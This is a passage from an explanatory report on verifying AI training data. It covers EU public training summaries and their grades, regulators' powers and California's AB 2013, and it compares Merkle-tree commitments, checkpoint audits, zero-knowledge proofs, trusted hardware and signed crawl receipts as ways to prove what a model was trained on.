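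A summary will rarely reveal benchmark leakage. If a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the developer has to name only those larger than 300 billion tokens. The three benchmarks in the watermarking experiment by Sander and colleagues totaled about half a million tokens. Leaked questions may also be part of a larger collection or posted on a code-sharing site, and finding that site on the domain list wouldn't show that the developer had copied the questions.

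Whether a reader can tell from the form that a developer used hazardous material depends on whether a known collection contains it. If a developer named the original LAION-5B instead of the cleaned version, a reader would know that the developer's sources included links to illegal images. But the part of the form about removing illegal content doesn't cover lawful publications that could help someone build a weapon. A hazardous source's absence from the domain list also doesn't prove that it was excluded from training, because the list may omit up to 90% of the domains.

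### How developers have filled in the form

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method divides the form into 242 checks, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives important items more weight. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. One person scores each summary and another verifies the result.

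A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the grade also counts information that the form makes optional. Blankvoort and colleagues skip checks that don't apply, so a developer can also get a high grade even if outsiders don't know what is in its data. The company Bria AI, for example, did well with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information.

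In January 2026, the researchers could find only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. By the time enforcement began in August, there were 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The summaries averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

The omissions were serious for anyone trying to trace a source. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't specify the version, so readers couldn't tell which snapshots to search. Some, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers. Other statements were too vague to check. For example, Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to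 filter illegal content.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, lists 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
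| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small developers of open models did best. They often have less to hide, since some already publish their data or rely on public datasets. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta earned more than a C for usefulness.

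The lab couldn't find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this analysis preliminary. Some of the models may not need their own summary, because one summary can cover several models if its contents would be the same for each.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had either not published a training summary or not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. The Office also sent some developers of the most advanced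 models requests about cybersecurity and safety.

The Commission didn't name the companies. A spokesperson quoted in *More than 30 AI companies were covered* said the Commission was only gathering information at this stage and talks with them continued. No finding or fine on training data seems to have followed by early December.

If the talks fail, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). Fines for breaching the rules on summaries can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

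The Office could learn much more from developers' documents than from the public summary. Most developers must also keep a technical file for regulators that covers where the training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. The Office can ask for this file and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

It is less certain that the Office can demand the dataset itself. Article 92 lets it access the model, including through source code, but doesn't mention training data. The Office could argue that it needs samples or crawl logs to check a developer's answers, and request them under Article 91. By contrast, the Act expressly gives national authorities access to training data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, when they need it to do their jobs.

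The Office also doesn't intend to settle whether a particular text was used. According to the European Commission's notice, it will supervise the summaries without assessing them work by work or checking for specific content. If a magazine complains about a missing domain list, the Office can require the developer to supply it. But the magazine still has to go to court to establish that the developer copied a certain article. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the burden of proof there falls on the rightholder.

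Access may not be enough for a full audit. Martino Lena argues that safety also depends on choices that developers don't have to disclose as such, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The threshold of a hazard filter is a similar choice. A regulator could receive the filter's code and still not learn why the developer accepted its error rate.

### Trade secrets and burden

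Developers' main argument against fuller disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. The form already accommodates much of this concern because it doesn't require the proportions of the data mix, the names of licensing partners or details of how developers curate their data, which are probably the parts most useful to a competitor.

The case for keeping crawled domains secret is weaker. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies may be reluctant to admit that they all draw on essentially the same public material. If so, a list of domains would be of little use to rivals, though rightholders could use it to work out whom to sue. The Law Society of Ireland raises the related concern that a summary published for EU purposes could expose a developer to claims elsewhere. The risk of such claims explains why a company would want to disclose as little as possible,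 but it isn't a reason to treat the information as a trade secret.

The other objection is cost. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, replies that if smaller developers can complete the form, well-funded laboratories can too. This argument is persuasive for new models, because a developer that keeps each page's address can count its domains automatically. It is weaker for old models whose developers discarded the addresses. The Commission lets those developers leave gaps if they explain why.

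### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation of their training data. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, so it covers models that the EU exempts until August 2027.

The developer must publish a high-level summary of its datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size and the period of collection. It must also say whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed them, and when it first used them. The date of first use, which the EU form has no field for, could help an auditor who needs to determine whether a site refused training between the crawl and the training run.

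AB 2013 is less specific about crawled data, however. It doesn't require developers to disclose crawler names, a list of top domains or the opt-outs they honoured. A developer could perhaps comply by saying that its data came from public websites and included copyrighted works, which would be true of almost every large language model. The law also sets no penalty of its own. Even so, xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech.

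### Presuming use when records are missing

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, saying that existing law is insufficient and calling for more transparency and fair payment for rightholders. The European Commission replied that it would explore further ways for rightholders to get the information they need and investigate how to strengthen their position when enforcing their rights.

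One much-discussed option is a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer trained on a work unless the developer proved otherwise. French senators introduced a bill along these lines in December 2025. The Commission's reply to Parliament doesn't propose such a presumption.

A recent EU case illustrates the problem that a presumption is meant to solve. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion, which doesn't bind the Court, also indicates that the mining exception can cover training language models. If the Court agrees, opt-outs will remain central to such disputes,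 but a publisher will still have to show that the developer used its work.

Under a presumption, the magazine in the invented example might only have to show that its article was online and that the company had failed to disclose its sources. The company would then have to produce records proving that it had left the article out. The magazine wouldn't have to extract the article from the model or obtain the company's files.

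Biga opposes the idea in *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta funded. He lists both a presumption of use and compulsory licensing of every work as major barriers to obtaining data, and argues that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work. Meta's funding doesn't make his argument wrong, and the burden on developers could be heavy. Proving that a work was excluded takes a complete record, so a small developer that had lost its logs could be liable for works it never used.

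A narrower rule would reduce that risk, for example by applying only when a developer has failed to publish a required summary or has ignored a formal request for its records. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep logs. An auditor still couldn't treat the presumption as evidence that a text was in the training data, since it only decides who loses when the evidence is missing. A court would also need a way to distinguish a genuine crawl log from one the developer wrote after the complaint.

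## Signed logs and cryptographic proofs of training data

A benchmark author can publish a hash of unused canary strings to prove later that nobody has changed them. A developer can do the same with its training data by computing a short fingerprint of the whole dataset before training starts and publishing it or giving it to a regulator.

### Building a Merkle tree

The fingerprint is usually the root of a Merkle tree, which lets an auditor check one document without downloading the rest. With four documents, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

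1. The developer hashes each document, which gives four strings of 32 bytes.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result. It does the same with C and D.
3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them once more. The result is the root.

To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the two supplied hashes. If the result equals the published root, C was in the dataset when the developer committed to it.

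With four documents in the dataset, a proof contains two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. With a billion documents, it contains 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 960 bytes. For the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, a proof would contain 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

A developer can also prove that a document is absent if it sorts the document hashes from lowest to highest before building the tree. It then proves that two hashes are next to each other in the tree, one lower than the missing document's hash and one higher. For a billion documents, this proof takes at most 1,920 bytes. The auditor also needs assurance that the developer sorted the whole tree correctly, since the check would miss a document in the wrong place.

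A proof of absence applies only to the exact text that was hashed. If the developer's copy of an article has one extra comma, its hash is completely different, and the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Such differences can arise by accident, because text extraction changes spacing and drops captions. Hashing a simplified version, in lower case and without punctuation, would catch the copy with the extra comma but not a paraphrase. The proof is therefore almost useless for hazardous material, which matters in any wording.

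A developer could also publish several roots and later reveal whichever one suits it. A regulator can prevent this by accepting only one root for each training run.

### Whether the developer used anything else

The root fixes a list of documents, but the developer may have trained on others as well. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a protocol for checking whether it did. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A government that reran the training of every model in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so the verifier instead applies tests that need little computation to every segment of the run and retrains only a few.

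The protocol first ties the training run to its data by having the developer derive a random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of one document would change the order, so the developer can't finish training and then find a more acceptable dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

A model predicts documents unusually well just after training on them, and this effect fades as training continues. The main low-compute test uses this effect. If the record is genuine, memorisation should peak, on average, at the checkpoint right after the training segment that contains the documents. If the verifier samples 1% of the documents, the new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

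Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and simulated four ways of cheating:

| Cheat | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier documents |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in memorisation where there should be one |
| Listing documents the model never saw | Too many listed documents with no sign of memorisation |
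| Adding undeclared documents | An unusually large change in the weights, and a mismatch when the verifier retrained the segment |

The last cheat matters most in an audit, and the protocol handles it least well. The memorisation test can't help, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried was computer code equal to 5% of one segment. That is about 25 million tokens, roughly fifty times the size of the three benchmarks in the watermarking experiment described earlier. They acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations.

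Retraining randomly chosen segments is likely to catch undeclared data only if that data is spread across many segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier retrains 20 of them. If 200 segments contain undeclared text, the chance of picking at least one is about 99%. If only 10 do, it is about 18%.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance. And the verifier has to see the developer's data, code and weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

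### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it followed a declared training procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and a GPT-2 step may well be harder to prove than a VGG-11 step.

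Recent work therefore concentrates on fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves LoRA steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the system's reported proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia, Xu and Wang ran the software, now called VeriLoRA, on a 13-billion-parameter model, proving one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 38 days on one larger GPU.

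The fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues connects such proofs to provenance. Each entry in its Merkle tree is a hash of a training example together with its source, licence and a fingerprint of the code that prepared it. The proof for each training step shows that the examples came from the committed tree and that the weights changed as the declared settings require. The software merges these proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

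The merged proof covers every step from the starting weights to the released ones, so it rules out undeclared data during fine-tuning. The developer can also prove that it stayed within a quota, such as at most 5% medical examples, without revealing which examples it used.

Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with small LoRA matrices and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. One pass through Akgül and colleagues' 200,000 examples, at 64 per step, would need 3,125 steps and about 15 hours of proving at the faster rate. But they don't report the size of the model they fine-tuned, so these times can't be compared with zkLoRA's. The proof also starts from a finished base model, so it doesn't cover the data used to pretrain that model.

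Some systems save time by not proving every training step. *ZKPROV* (2025), for example, binds a model to authorised datasets through signed metadata. This could help a hospital show that it trained a model on approved records, but it is harder to show that the model used no other data.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. The proof does not cover training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds. A developer could use this method to run the rank test for canary strings and prove the results without giving the auditor access to the model. Proving the results for 1,000 strings one at a time would take about 36 hours.

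The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a more flexible system. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that the weights resulted from training on the dataset, and later answers auditors' queries with further proofs. Unlike with a Merkle tree, an auditor can find out, for example, how many documents carry a refusal or whether any document closely resembles a benchmark question. However, ZkAudit also depends on a proof of training, which is too slow for large models.

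### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is much faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and that anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also protect their own memory and the links between chips.

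*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that runs on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. It hashes the training data, the settings and the finished model, and the processor signs the result. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so someone could swap documents on the disk during training. The system therefore hashes each document, along with its position in the dataset, when the training program reads it. It combines these hashes so that the reading order doesn't affect the result.

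The team trained GPT-2 from scratch on a collection of novels, which took nearly seven hours. Measurement and attestation added 0.014% to the training time when the data was in protected memory and 5.6% when it stayed on disk. For fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, they added 0.19% and 1.4%, respectively. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected environment itself, because the comparison runs used it too.

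The threat model excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. This is a serious gap when the audited company owns the building and the machines. The largest models also have to be trained across many machines, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of such training to future work.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise for models too large to train in protected memory. The developer trains on ordinary hardware and commits to hashes of the intermediate states. Trusted hardware later recomputes a sample of the steps. The odds of detection are the same as when a verifier retrains random segments, so undeclared data in a few unsampled steps would go undetected.

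| System | Models tested | Reported cost | Main gap for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining segments (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus retraining | Small additions |
| Proof of LoRA steps (Liao and colleagues) | Up to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step | Pretraining |
| Proof of LoRA steps with provenance (Akgül and colleagues) | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Pretraining |
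| Trusted hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | GPT-2 trained, 8 billion parameters fine-tuned | 0.014–5.6% extra training time | Physical attacks, training on many machines |

### Adding provenance signals to the record

Most of these systems would work just as well on a dataset with no provenance information. To make the record useful for restricted data, the developer has to save each page's signals at collection, before text extraction removes them. For the magazine article in the earlier invented example, the crawler could store:

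```
address:     https://magazine.example/story
fetched:     2022-03-14 09:20 UTC
robots.txt:  hash of the copy received that day
TDMRep:      not set in the page header
licence:     none found
raw page:    hash of the file as received
text:        hash of the extracted text
```

The crawler hashes this whole record to make one entry in the tree, and its operator publishes the root each day. The operator also has to keep the hashed files, since nobody can recover a robots.txt file from its hash. The files take little space, because all the pages collected from a site that day can share one copy.

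Anyone who later trains on the article can then show which robots.txt file applied when the crawler collected it. If the developer checks the site again before training, it can add a second dated record. The auditor would then have evidence for both dates, leaving only the legal question of which date counts.

When a developer filters near-copies out of its training data, it should also keep the records of the discarded copies, since one of those records may contain a refusal to allow training.

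### Signed access records

In all of this, the developer or its crawler writes the record. Two designs from 2026 involve the other side as well.

Under *terms.txt*, a website posts a file that sets terms for each path and purpose, such as a charge of $0.002 per request for AI training. The crawler signs its request and declares a purpose. The site replies with the page and a signed receipt listing the crawler's operator, the declared purpose, the version of the terms, the path and the time. It also adds the receipt to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so removing an old entry breaks the chain.

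Chowdhury built a working prototype in about 600 lines of code. In a test on a single machine without real internet traffic, signed requests took 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds longer than ordinary ones. The receipt doesn't include a hash of the page, though one would be easy to add. Without it, an auditor can't tell from the receipt which version of the page the crawler received if the site changes the text.

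*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a signed ledger of content licences. An AI company gets a licence token from a broker, which records the transaction in the ledger and regularly publishes a signed Merkle root. The publisher checks the token, delivers the page and reports its hash. By default, the broker fetches 5% of the pages itself to see whether the hashes match. An auditor can use the Merkle root to verify that a particular licence was in the ledger and that nobody has changed the entry since.

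Baskaran and colleagues give performance targets and planned experiments for the Aegon design, but no measurements. Aegon also requires everyone to trust the broker, which holds the signing key and runs the ledger.

The design works better for systems that look up pages to answer questions than for training. The AI company logs when it fetches a page, splits it into pieces, retrieves a piece or cites it, but the design has no log entry for training. A company could license an article for answering questions, log every permitted use and still copy the text into a separate training pipeline. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to contracts and audit rights.

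### False entries and missing data

No scheme can correct a false entry made at collection. If a crawler's operator records a permissive robots.txt file when the site sent a refusal, the Merkle tree preserves the false version. An auditor might catch this by comparing the entry with Common Crawl's copy from about the same date. A receipt signed by the website is harder to fake, but a pirate site can sign a receipt for a book it has no right to distribute. None of the cryptographic checks described here would have detected the false MIT licence on Books3.

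A developer can also leave data out of the record, and a commitment alone can't reveal the omission. A proof of every training step, or trusted hardware that works as intended, can rule out undeclared data in the run it covers, but not in earlier runs. The developer could start from weights already trained on restricted books. It could also train a second model on those books without any record, use that model to generate new text, and truthfully record the text as synthetic data. To rule out both, the auditor would need equally strong records for every model that supplied weights or text.

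The auditor also has to confirm that the model the company released is the one its proofs cover. If the weights are open, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the proof. With a commercial service, the company would have to attest to which model produced each answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can do this, but it raised the total time for a single question to Llama-3.1-8B from about 15 seconds to 43.
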